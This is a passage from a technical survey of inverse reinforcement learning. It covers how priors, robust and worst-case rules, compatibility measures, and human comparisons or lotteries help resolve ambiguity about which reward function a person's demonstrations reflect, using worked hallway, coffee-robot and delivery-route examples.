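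Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, keep a probability for every reward function instead of returning just one. The starting probabilities are the prior. For two rewards and demonstrations $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R_1\mid D)}{P(R_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid R_1)}{P(D\mid R_2)}\times\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

If both rewards make the demonstrations equally likely, the first factor on the right is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. For example, a person who never errs is equally likely to go to door A whether B or C is dangerous. A robot that starts with nine-to-one odds that C is dangerous rather than B will therefore have the same odds after watching a thousand mornings. Those odds are useful if they came from real knowledge about the building, but if somebody guessed them, no number of demonstrations will correct them.

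An obvious way to avoid guessing is a flat prior, such as Ramachandran and Amir's, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally probable. Lazzati and Metelli show in the centroid paper that this prior still favours some behaviours over others. In their example, an agent in one room can stay there or leave for good to a second room, where it has two ways of spending its time. When the agent is very patient, leaving is optimal with probability 2/3, because staying offers one reward and leaving offers the better of two. They examine one of the four possible policies, which is to stay in the first room and prefer a particular activity in the second. Under the flat prior, this policy is optimal with probability 1/6, rather than the 1/4 it would have if all four were equally likely.

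For optimal demonstrators, this bias cancels out on average across randomly drawn environments, but a robot usually has to work in a particular one. Lazzati and Metelli therefore replace the flat prior with one that limits the size of the values and advantages a reward produces, rather than the size of the reward itself. This prior gives every deterministic policy an equal share of the probability when the demonstrator is optimal, and they prove similar results for the two noisy models of behaviour. However, the prior changes with the environment and the assumed model of the person, and it may be biased in the new environment where the robot will act. The analyst has to choose between being neutral about rewards and being neutral about behaviour.

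### Averaging over everything that fits

A prior also gives a way to act without selecting a reward. The robot can choose the policy π with the lowest average regret over the feasible set, where $w(r)$ is the weight of reward $r$:

$$\int w(r)\,\big[J^*(r)-J^{\pi}(r)\big]\,dr$$

Here $J^{\pi}(r)$ is the expected return of the policy under $r$, and $J^*(r)$ is the best possible return. Since $J^*(r)$ is the same for every policy, the robot only needs to maximize the average of $J^{\pi}(r)$. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the average return over many rewards equals the return under the average reward. The problem therefore reduces to ordinary planning with one reward function, the centroid of the weighted feasible set.

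Earlier Bayesian methods approximate this average by random sampling. With their own prior, Lazzati and Metelli derive it exactly, up to a harmless rescaling:

- For an optimal demonstrator, the centroid is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for every other action in the same state. In a state that the person never visited, all actions get the same number, one divided by the number of actions.
- For the maximum-causal-entropy model, it is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the logarithm of the person's own action probability.
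- For the Boltzmann-rational model, it is the same logarithm measured from the person's most frequent action, $\log\big(\pi(a\mid s)/\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\big)$.

For the maximum-causal-entropy model, averaging over everything the person might want produces a reward that records only the observed behaviour. The other two models give much the same result. Under all three, the robot keeps pushing at door A when it sticks.

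Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is also optimal under the true reward, which is enough for imitation. For a changed environment, they ran simulations on a 10 by 10 grid where the arrow actions now moved the agent in the opposite direction. The resulting policies came close to one built to match the expert's visits and actions as closely as possible. These simulations illustrate the behaviour but don't measure regret under a known true reward. In 2017, Fu and colleagues found that the logarithmic reward could lead to errors in new environments, and added assumptions to shrink the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli's 2025 result gives a reason to use that reward when no such assumptions are available, but doesn't remove the errors.

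### Preparing for the worst candidate

A more cautious approach is to judge each policy by the candidate reward under which it does worst. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning*, describe this as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent then picks the reward that makes the policy look worst compared with the demonstrator. The learner solves

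$$\min_{\pi}\max_{r}\big[J^{\pi_E}(r)-J^{\pi}(r)\big]$$

where $\pi_E$ is the person's policy. Syed and Schapire let the opponent choose the importance of each feature but not whether it is good or bad, and this allows the learner to do better than the person. Suppose a person takes eight moves to reach the desk and clips one rug tile on the way. A robot that goes round the rug takes six moves and touches no rug. If moves and rug tiles are both undesirable, with weights that add up to 1, the robot comes out at least one point ahead however the opponent divides the weights.

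Lazzati and Metelli extend this idea in the robustness paper to any kind of feedback and any use of the learned reward. A use $g$ consists of a set of options $x$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}_g(r,x)$, which is the harm done by choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. When the robot has to choose a policy, the loss is the regret. With $\mathcal{R}$ for the feasible set, the robust choice is

$$x^{*}\in\arg\min_{x}\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\mathcal{L}_g(r,x)$$

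and the loss that remains in the worst case is

$$\mathcal{I}_g=\min_{x}\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\mathcal{L}_g(r,x)$$

They call $\mathcal{I}_g$ the uninformativeness of the data for that use. If the two rewards in the hallway table are the only candidates, the demonstrations have an uninformativeness of 0 for leaving when all the doors work. For leaving when A sticks, it is 15, which the robot achieves by waiting for the locksmith. The framework of Skalse and colleagues gives only a yes-or-no answer. A number is more useful when candidates nearly agree. If one reward assigns two actions values of 1 and 0, and another assigns them 0.99 and 1, the best action depends on the reward, but a robot that takes the first action loses at most 0.01.

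A small experiment shows how much uncertainty can remain. A simulated person, Alice, values three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers a driver who always steers right to one who always steers left, and the correct answer is 0.39. It receives six pieces of feedback consistent with her values, drawn from demonstrations and from comparisons of trajectories and whole policies. The rewards that fit all six give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. Because this range includes both negative and positive numbers, the feedback doesn't determine which driver Alice prefers. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an algorithm that used an arbitrary fitting reward could be wrong by about 1.64.

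The robust reward may lie outside the feasible set. In one of the paper's examples, a robot chooses once among three actions, here called left, right and middle. One candidate reward rates them at 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other at 0, 1 and 0.5. Choosing left or right risks losing a full point, while choosing middle loses half a point under either candidate. To make the robot choose middle, a designer must give it a reward that ranks middle first, but neither candidate nor any blend of the two does so. A strict tiebreaker selects only among rewards that explain the data, so it cannot return this reward. Choosing middle is useful only while nobody knows which candidate is right.

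How much the robot gains from choosing a robust reward depends on the loss. If the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, the robust choice at best halves the worst-case error of an arbitrary pick. The gain can be far greater for planning, because the feasible set includes rewards under which all policies are equally good, and a robot that picks one of them may do anything. In the original environment, a robust reward that makes only the demonstrated policy optimal reduces the planning loss to zero.

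Worst-case choice needs limits on the rewards. In the centroid paper, Lazzati and Metelli construct a case where, without limits, every policy has infinite worst-case regret, so the rule can't distinguish between them. They also say it is unclear what bias a particular set of limits introduces. The robust policy is generally hard to compute, although the algorithm in the robustness paper is efficient for questions like the one in Alice's example.

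### Grading rewards by compatibility

The feasible set treats a reward that misses by a hair like one that is completely wrong. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, propose a graded measure, the non-compatibility of a reward with the demonstrator:

$$\overline{\mathcal{C}}(r)=J^*(r)-J^{\pi_E}(r)$$

This is the regret the person's own behaviour would have if $r$ were the true reward. In their example, a woman can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup, and always takes the muffin.

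| Reward function | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake slightly ahead | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Tastes reversed | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup slightly ahead, cake hated | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all three false rewards. The graded measure correctly separates "cake slightly ahead", which is nearly right, from "tastes reversed". But "soup slightly ahead" gets the same score as "cake slightly ahead", because the score depends only on how far the muffin falls short of the best dish. When the muffins run out, a robot with the "soup slightly ahead" reward serves soup, with a regret of 1.99, while one with the "cake slightly ahead" reward serves cake, with zero regret.

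An algorithm using this measure accepts every reward whose non-compatibility is below a threshold, which makes the set of candidates larger. The measure was not meant to single out one reward. Its advantage is that it can require less data when there are many states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed to learn the feasible set grows with the number of states, even when rewards and transitions have a simple linear structure. Under the same structure, the data needed to grade one reward depends on the number of features instead. The algorithm estimates the person's return from the demonstrations and the best possible return from exploring the environment, then subtracts the first from the second. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the method to people whose regret lies within a known range, and to datasets that the algorithm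 cannot add to.

Lazzati and colleagues claim no progress on the ambiguity itself. They state in the 2024 paper that no refinement of the objective can identify the true reward without further information about it, such as preferences.

### Does the choice depend on what the person wants?

All these rules use the demonstrations, so they do depend on the person up to a point. Beyond that point, other things decide between candidates such as "B is dangerous" and "C is dangerous":

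| Rule | What decides between rewards that fit equally well |
|---|---|
| Margin with small rewards | The gap to the next-best action and the size of the numbers |
| Feature matching | Nothing, since the robot copies averages |
| Maximum entropy | The optimiser's starting values and stopping point |
| Bayesian IRL | The prior |
| Reward centroid | A prior that gives every policy an equal share |
| Worst case | The limits on the rewards and the intended use |
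| Compatibility | Nothing, since all rewards below the threshold remain |

Two hypothetical people leave by door A every morning, a woman because door C is dangerous for her and a man because door B is dangerous for him. Their demonstrations are identical, so any rule that uses only demonstrations and fixed settings gives both the same robot policy. If door A sticks and the robot always opens B, its regret is zero for the woman and 105 for the man. If it opens B or C at random, the two regrets still add up to 105 on average. Waiting for the locksmith lowers the total to 30, the lowest any single policy can reach. To bring the total to zero, the robot needs information that distinguishes the two people.

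The robot may not need to ask. The robust policy loses at most the uninformativeness $\mathcal{I}_g$, so even a perfect answer can't reduce the loss by more than that, and when $\mathcal{I}_g$ is small, a question wastes the person's time. A good prior can also make asking unnecessary. If $p$ is the probability that B is the dangerous door, opening B has an expected regret of $105p$, which is less than the 15 points for waiting whenever $p$ is below one in seven. At a probability of one in a hundred, the expected regret is about 1, so a question isn't worth asking if it would annoy the person by more than one point. Inverse reward design, which treats a designer's written reward only as evidence of what the designer intended, can likewise lead a robot to avoid situations that the designer didn't foresee.

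Both alternatives depend on conditions that may not hold. The cautious robot in the hallway needs an option whose value is known and limits on how bad the other options can be. The prior of one in a hundred needs a source. If that source is a survey of other people in the building, the method still relies on asking for human preferences, though not those of the person at the door. Even if the survey is right about almost everyone, a robot that relies on it may still send an exceptional person through a dangerous door, and that person's habit of using door A will never correct the error. Where uninformativeness remains too large, Lazzati and Metelli see only two options: collecting more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee than a worst-case one. In the hallway, the cautious robot loses 15 points every time door A sticks, whereas the person would have to say only once which of the other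 doors is safe.

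## What can a human comparison settle that demonstrations leave open?

In the hallway only two candidates remained, so it was obvious what to ask. More often the candidates form a continuous range, and a question divides that range at some point. Suppose a robot carries parcels through buildings for someone who cares about two features of a route: how many minutes it takes, and how many people the robot passes at close quarters (its exposure). The cost of a route, which is its return with the sign reversed, is

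$$\text{cost} = w\cdot\text{minutes} + (1-w)\cdot\text{exposure}$$

The robot doesn't know $w$, a number between 0 and 1. It has seen the person take route A through a building that also had routes B and C. It now has to make a delivery in a new building, where the only routes are D and E.

| Route | Building | Minutes | Exposure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | 4 | 1 | 1 + 3w |
| B | Old | 2 | 4 | 4 − 2w |
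| C | Old | 9 | 0 | 9w |
| D | New | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | New | 6 | 1 | 1 + 5w |

If the person never errs, A must be better than B, which requires $w < 0.6$, and better than C, which requires $w > 1/6$. In the new building, D is better than E only if $w > 0.4$. Because 0.4 lies between 1/6 and 0.6, the demonstration is consistent with either order of D and E.

If the robot doesn't ask, it can use the worst-case rule. E's regret is largest at $w = 0.6$, where its cost is 4 and D's is 3, a regret of 1. D's regret is largest at $w = 1/6$, where its cost is 3 and E's is 1.83, a regret of 1.17. E is therefore the safer route. If the robot asks which route the person prefers and the person answers correctly, the regret on this choice falls to 0, whichever route the person names.

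A robot with a probability for each value of $w$ can also work out what the answer is worth on average. If all values between 1/6 and 0.6 are equally likely, E has an expected regret of 0.23, so for a single delivery the question is worth asking if it bothers the person by less than that. The probability that the person prefers D is 46 per cent. If the person makes no mistakes, the answer carries about 0.996 bits of information, where one bit is the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, it would carry only about 0.06 bits, because people would often choose the wrong route when the two differ so little in cost.

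The robot could also have asked the person to compare B and C, two routes in the old building that they have never taken. The demonstration shows that A is the best of the three routes but leaves the order of B and C open, and B is better than C only if $w$ exceeds 4/11, or about 0.36. The answer can therefore settle most of the uncertainty about the new building, which the person has never seen. If they rank C above B, then $w$ is below 4/11 and E is the right choice there. If they rank B above C, the robot should switch to D, and its worst-case regret is 0.18 instead of 1.

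### Each answer cuts the feasible set

The same thing happens with any number of features. If the return of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, $\theta\cdot f(\xi)$, an error-free preference for $\xi_1$ over $\xi_2$ means that

$$\theta\cdot\big(f(\xi_1)-f(\xi_2)\big)\ge 0$$

As Jeon and colleagues point out, a comparison between two trajectories draws a flat boundary through the space of possible reward weights and leaves only the weights on one side. A demonstration amounts to a set of comparisons in which the person prefers the demonstrated trajectory to every other trajectory they could have produced. In their rug-and-goal example, a comparison removes only the rewards that favour the rug, while one demonstration also rules out rewards that favour getting the rug dirty and rewards that penalise the goal.

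When several pieces of feedback are available, Lazzati and Metelli define the feasible set as the rewards that fit all of them, so more feedback can never enlarge it. In the route example, the demonstration limits $w$ to the range from 1/6 to 0.6, and an answer in favour of D limits it to the range from 0.4 to 1. Together they leave the range from 0.4 to 0.6, which settles the choice between D and E but not every other choice. If a third building offered routes like B and D, their order would depend on whether $w$ exceeds 0.5, so the robot would need another answer.

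Some questions can't shrink the set at all. Suppose the person also minds the robot using the lift, which adds $v$ to the cost of a route for each ride, and all five routes include exactly one ride. The difference in cost between A and B is then

$$2w-3(1-w)+v(1-1)$$

The last term is zero for every value of $v$, and the same cancellation happens for every other pair, so ranking any number of pairs from these five routes can't reveal $v$. The person's mistakes don't help either, since the Bradley–Terry probabilities also depend only on differences. If the next building has a ramp that avoids the lift but takes three minutes longer, the robot should use the ramp only if $v$ exceeds $3w$, and it has no information about whether it does.

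The remedy is to have the person compare two routes that differ in lift rides. An advantage of comparisons is that the routes needn't exist in any building the person uses, because a simulator can produce the recordings. But the designer has to know that lift rides might matter. In his doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) considers it unrealistic to eliminate all ambiguity from IRL, except possibly in very narrow domains.

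### What unlimited comparisons reveal

Skalse and colleagues describe a data source by the changes to the reward that it cannot reveal, and they apply this framework to comparisons as well as demonstrations. Their results for comparisons depend on what the person compares and whether the answers contain errors. The person may compare whole trajectories, which run from a possible starting state to the end, or fragments, which can begin anywhere and have any length. The answers may be noiseless, meaning that the person always names the option with the higher return, or they may contain errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known β.

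| What the person compares | Errors | Changes to the reward that unlimited data cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | Bradley–Terry | Rewards for transitions that can never happen |
| Whole trajectories | Bradley–Terry | Potential shaping with the same potential on every starting state; rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach |
| Fragments | None | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number; rewards for transitions that can never happen; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
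| Whole trajectories | None | At least: potential shaping with the same potential on every starting state; multiplying all rewards by a positive number; rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach |

The last row is only a lower bound, and Skalse and colleagues leave the exact answer open.

As with demonstrations, a person who errs in a known way reveals more than one who never errs. The proof for fragments shows why. The person compares a single move with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens and the return is zero. If they prefer the move with probability $p$, its reward is

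$$R=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If β = 1 and someone chooses "the robot drives onto the rug" over "nothing happens" 4.7 per cent of the time, they must give that move a reward of −3. Someone who never errs would always choose "nothing happens", so the observer would learn only that the reward is negative.

In the route example, too, noisy answers give more information about $w$ in the limit than error-free ones, but each answer gives far less. An error-free ranking of all five routes only places $w$ in one of seven intervals between 1/6 and 0.6, the widest of which has a width of 0.1. But if the person chooses D over E exactly 60 per cent of the time, with β = 1, the difference in cost must be log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and so $w$ is 0.48. To estimate that percentage well enough to get $w$ to within about 0.02 (one standard error), the robot would have to ask this one question about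 400 times and get an independent answer each time.

For all three standard models of the demonstrator, comparisons of whole trajectories with Bradley–Terry errors reveal everything about the reward that recorded demonstrations from the same environment can, and more. For example, no number of demonstrations can distinguish the true reward from a false one that gives the coffee robot 0 for getting onto the rug and −28 for slipping, but human comparisons of two recordings can. In one recording, the robot slips once at the edge of the rug and then crosses. In the other, it takes the fourteen-move loop through the hallway.

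| Recording | Return under the true reward | Return under the false reward |
|---|---|---|
| One slip, then across the rug | 1 | −23 |
| Fourteen-move loop | −4 | −4 |

The person would prefer the crossing under the true reward and the loop under the false one, so a single error-free answer is enough to identify the true reward. The person judges a recording of what happened, whereas a demonstrator chooses an action before knowing whether the wheels will slip.

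Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories help a learned reward transfer to new environments. The theorem about arbitrary targets in a changed environment relies on moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action, and these comparisons reveal any such move. The remaining ambiguity doesn't affect the optimal policies as long as the discount rate stays the same and the new environment contains no transitions that were unreachable in the old one, because potential shaping then preserves those policies.

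With unlimited comparisons of this kind, demonstrations only reduce the number of questions the robot needs to ask. The reduction is small in the route example. To find $w$ to within 0.01 with error-free questions that each halve the range, the robot needs six questions if it starts from the full range of 0 to 1, and five if it has seen the demonstration. The reduction grows with the number of alternatives the person rejects. A demonstration chosen from a thousand possible routes can carry up to ten bits, while a comparison can carry at most one. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, a robot picked whichever type of feedback it expected to be most informative. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

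Demonstrations and comparisons can complement each other when the human's answers contain no errors. Demonstrations with Boltzmann errors and a known β reveal the scale of the reward, which error-free comparisons never do. The comparison of the slip with the loop adds information that the demonstrations cannot provide. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources rules out reward functions that the other leaves open, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. However, they found that most sources have similar kinds of ambiguity within one environment, and they expect combining data across environments to help more.

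The results for fragments also assume that the person adds up the rewards within each clip and ignores what the clip leads to. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Suppose one clip shows the coffee robot making two moves along the detour towards the desk, and another shows it making two moves back the way it came. Both clips earn −2, so people who only add up rewards should choose between them at random, but most would presumably prefer the clip in which the robot makes progress. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is the sum of what each action gives up compared with the best action available. They prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

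They also prove that comparisons based on summed rewards may fail to do so if the answers contain no noise, if episodes can differ in length, or if each clip is a single step. This is consistent with the first row of the table, where noisy comparisons of fragments reveal almost everything, because those fragments can differ in length, while Knox and colleagues compare only clips of equal length. When the lengths are equal, adding 2 points to every move raises both totals by the same amount, so no answer can reveal the change. The change still affects behavior, because a robot that gains a point for each move across bare floor has no reason ever to arrive. Comparing a move with an empty fragment would reveal the extra 2 points. The two models make identical predictions for two recordings that start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events, so the route example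 doesn't depend on which model is right.

### Choices that involve risk

A person can compare guaranteed outcomes without error and still leave a robot unable to choose between a safe action and a risky one. Suppose the person prefers hot coffee to lukewarm coffee, and lukewarm coffee to coffee spilled on the floor. The robot can drive slowly, which always delivers lukewarm coffee, or quickly, which delivers hot coffee 70 per cent of the time and spills it otherwise.

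| Reward function | Hot | Lukewarm | Spilled | Driving slowly | Driving quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lukewarm is nearly as good" | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| "Lukewarm is barely worth having" | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

Both reward functions rank any two of the three outcomes the same way, but they disagree about how fast to drive. The ranking places lukewarm coffee between the other two outcomes but doesn't show how close it is to each, which the robot must know to calculate expected reward. Skalse and colleagues found that in a fixed environment most data sources are good enough for computing an optimal policy, and they name noiseless comparisons as an exception for this reason. Without chance events, the problem doesn't arise for whole trajectories from the same start, because the robot can produce the trajectory that ranks highest.

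The robot can get the missing distances by asking about lotteries, which are gambles with stated chances. It could ask whether the person would rather have lukewarm coffee for certain or a 70 per cent chance of hot coffee with a 30 per cent chance of a spill. By varying the chances until the person is indifferent, it can locate the value of lukewarm coffee on the scale from spilled to hot. This classic method, from von Neumann and Morgenstern, assumes that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories determine the reward except for its scale, potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and the rewards of transitions that the agent cannot reach.

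A robot can also ask the question without percentages by having the person compare two policies, a form of feedback that Lazzati and Metelli introduce. A policy is in effect a lottery over trajectories, and someone who has seen a month of deliveries by a slow robot and a month by a fast one can say which they would rather have. Comparing two single trips can't replace this, because on most days the fast robot delivers hot coffee without a spill, so a single trip usually wouldn't show the risk.

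### When an answer contradicts the demonstrations

So far every answer has agreed with some reward in the feasible set. Suppose the robot now shows the person two more routes, F with 5 minutes and an exposure of 1, and G with 4 minutes and an exposure of 5. G has the higher reward only if $w$ exceeds 0.8. The person's choice of A in the old building puts $w$ below 0.6, so they should prefer F, but they choose G.

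If the robot treats both the demonstration and the comparison as hard constraints, no reward function satisfies them. A strict tiebreaker avoids this by giving the demonstration priority, so comparisons can only choose among values between 1/6 and 0.6. All of these values predict F, so the robot has to treat the answer as a mistake. It might move its estimate towards 0.6, where the mistake is least unlikely, but no number of further answers can move it past 0.6.

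Joint inference instead multiplies the probabilities of all the observations under each candidate reward. In the version that Jeon and colleagues give, each type of feedback $i$ has its own reliability $\beta_i$, and the probability of the observed choices $c_1,\dots,c_n$ under a reward $r$ is

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid r)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp\big(\beta_i\,r(c_i)\big)}{\sum_{c\in C_i}\exp\big(\beta_i\,r(c)\big)}$$

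where $C_i$ is the set of options and $r(c)$ is the return of option $c$. To keep the arithmetic short, let $w$ be either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal probability at the start, and let β be 1 for both kinds of data. The probability of taking A in the old building is 0.57 if $w$ is 0.5 and 0.18 if it is 0.9, so the demonstration favours 0.5 by about 3.2 to 1. The probability of choosing G is 0.18 if $w$ is 0.5 and 0.62 if it is 0.9, so the answer favours 0.9 by about 3.4 to 1.

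| Data | Probability that w is 0.5 | Probability that w is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 76% | 24% |
| One demonstration and one answer | 48% | 52% |
| One demonstration and two such answers | 21% | 79% |

After the second answer, the robot will probably take B if it returns to the old building, although the person took A there. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the answers or the demonstration deserve more trust. If the person walks that way every day but answers questions on a phone while doing something else, the answers should have a smaller β. With a β of 0.2 for the answers, it takes six answers to outweigh the one demonstration.

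Strict tiebreaking is the extreme case of joint inference in which the demonstrations have an infinite β and the answers have a finite one. This is a strong assumption, because one careless demonstration can permanently exclude the true reward. With a finite β for both, joint inference can recover from such an error, but a run of careless answers can also overturn a sound demonstration. The designer also has to give a numerical estimate of each source's reliability, and if that estimate is wrong, incorrect or misread answers cause further problems.

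### Wanting something other than what one does

Both approaches assume that the demonstrations and the answers come from the same reward function. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption for driving. Earlier work had used IRL to learn a user's driving style so that an autonomous car could adopt it. Basu and colleagues suspected that people want different things as passengers than as drivers.

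Their 15 participants, all students, first drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. At a later session they sat as passengers while the simulated car repeated some of the same manoeuvres, grouped into four tasks such as changing lanes behind a slow car or turning left at a junction. For each task they experienced four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was theirs, and changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings because people in a pilot study had recognised their own jerky braking. The participants then rated each style on a seven-point scale, both for how much they would want it for everyday use and for how closely it resembled their own driving. These ratings put the styles in order, as pairwise comparisons would.

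Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. The researchers scored each style for defensiveness from measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at junctions. On average, people preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). The difference was significant for only two of the four tasks, and on the first task people on average chose a more aggressive style than their own.

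The participants mostly didn't notice the discrepancy. On each task, between 80 and 93 per cent of them preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46 and 67 per cent were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with that of their actual style. One participant complained that a car left more room than they would have, although it was reproducing their own driving. Asking people whether they want a car that drives as they do would therefore have been misleading, because most would have said yes with a different style in mind.

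The study is small, and its p-value probably makes the result look firmer than it is. The test used about 60 data points from 15 people because it counted each task separately and counted a participant more than once when styles tied for first place. Ratings by one person are unlikely to be independent. The simulator also gave no sense of motion, which may have affected how fast the car seemed to go. Six participants never preferred another style to their own, so their demonstrations were not a bad guide. The usual assumption may also hold for people who trust AI and self-driving cars at least somewhat. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that Nojoumian and Craig found no significant difference in this group between how aggressively people drove and how aggressively they wanted a car to drive.

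For the people who want a car that drives more defensively than they do, neither way of combining the data works as intended. A strict tiebreaker keeps only rewards under which their own driving is optimal, so their ratings have to be treated as errors. Joint inference fits one reward to both the driving and the ratings, which produces a car that is more cautious than they are as drivers but less cautious than they want as passengers. More data of both kinds would only increase confidence in this compromise. Basu and colleagues suggest using other kinds of input alongside the demonstrations to learn how far a person's wishes as a passenger differ from their driving. The car would then start from the demonstrated driving style and depart from it as far as the passenger's judgements indicate.

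## How have demonstrations and comparisons been combined, and did it work?

The passengers in the driving study could rate only the styles the researchers prepared. A robot that can generate its own recordings can also choose what to ask, and much of the work on combining demonstrations with comparisons is about that choice. At first, one group of researchers asked people questions without using demonstrations, while another treated demonstrations as evidence of preference and asked no questions.

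### Questions without demonstrations

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) describes a system meant to spare users the work of writing out a whole reward function. The system starts with an upper and a lower limit for each reward and narrows these ranges with yes-or-no questions such as "Is this reward at least 3?" It stops when some policy is good enough under all the rewards that remain possible, rather than trying to learn every reward.

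Let $f$ list how often a policy takes each action in each state, after discounting, so that the policy's return under a reward $r$ is $r\cdot f$. With $\mathcal{R}$ for the feasible set, the system computes the minimax regret

$$\text{MMR}(\mathcal{R})=\min_{f}\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big[\max_{g} r\cdot g-r\cdot f\Big]$$

where $g$ is the best policy for $r$. This is the same quantity as Lazzati and Metelli's uninformativeness when the robot's task is to choose a policy.

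Ideally the system would ask the question that lowers this number most, but Regan and Boutilier use a rule that needs less computation. For each reward, they multiply the width of its range by how often the cautious policy, or its strongest rival, collects that reward. They then ask about the midpoint of the range with the highest product.

Suppose the coffee robot knows that the extra penalty is between 0 and 4 points for each rug tile and between 0 and 10 for a tile behind the sofa. Without discounting, the detour earns 4 points and the route across the rug earns between −2 and 6. If the robot must commit to one route, the detour is safer, with a regret of at most 2. The sofa penalty has the wider range, but neither route crosses that tile, so the robot asks whether the penalty for a rug tile is at least 2. If the answer is yes, crossing the rug earns at most 2, so the detour is certain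 to be best even though the robot has learned nothing more about the sofa tile.

Regan and Boutilier tested this rule on 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, using a simulated user who gave correct answers. On average, the system found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. By the end, the ranges still had 68 per cent of their original total width. A rival rule that always halved the widest range cut the total width to 16 per cent but reduced regret more slowly.

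They also compared minimax regret with the maximin criterion, which picks the policy with the highest return in its worst case. Maximin can be too pessimistic because it gives great weight to rewards under which every policy does badly and the choice of policy hardly matters. In a second task, which had 900 rewards, the system had to divide computing resources between two servers. The minimax-regret version needed about 200 questions to bring regret almost to zero and asked about only 12 per cent of the rewards, while the maximin version asked about 68 per cent.

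Exact minimax regret is slow to compute, so later work looked for approximations. Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* restricts the calculation to policies that are optimal for at least one feasible reward. Their *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* replaces policies in this set with new ones as answers rule them out, with a guaranteed limit on the error. It also describes how demonstrations could be used, since observed behaviour narrows the set of feasible rewards just as an answer does, but its experiments use only questions about the size of single rewards. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* later applied minimax regret to a different kind of question, in which a robot asks which features of its surroundings it may change.

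The simulated users never made mistakes, but one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true reward. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work. They also warned that people may confuse a state's own reward with the rewards that follow it. For example, someone asked about the tile next to the desk might rate it highly because the coffee is about to arrive, although the tile itself has no reward.

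### Demonstrations without questions

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat IRL itself as a problem of finding out preferences. Their method doesn't ask the person anything. It extends Bayesian IRL by estimating the reward and the demonstrator's reliability together:

$$P(R,\beta\mid D)\propto P(R)\,P(\beta)\prod_{t}\pi_{R,\beta}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

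The last factor is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational person with reward $R$ and reliability β would take each recorded action. In the experiments, the prior confines rewards to values between 0 and 1, which limits how much larger rewards can offset a smaller β.

Estimating the demonstrator's reliability lets the robot do better than the demonstrator. If a person steers onto the rug on a few trips and around it on all the others, the method can treat the exceptions as mistakes, and the robot avoids the rug every time. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the method with simulated demonstrators in random decision problems and mazes, and averaged the results over 100 environments. The simpler of their two algorithms consistently lost less value than the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. On average, none of three earlier IRL methods improved on the demonstrator.

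The robot was tested in the same environment where it had watched the demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that the method can distinguish between rewards that would lead to different behavior if the environment changed. If two rewards make the recorded actions equally likely, the choice between them still depends on the prior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis considered active questioning a very interesting direction but left it for future work.

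### DemPref: a belief, a question and an update

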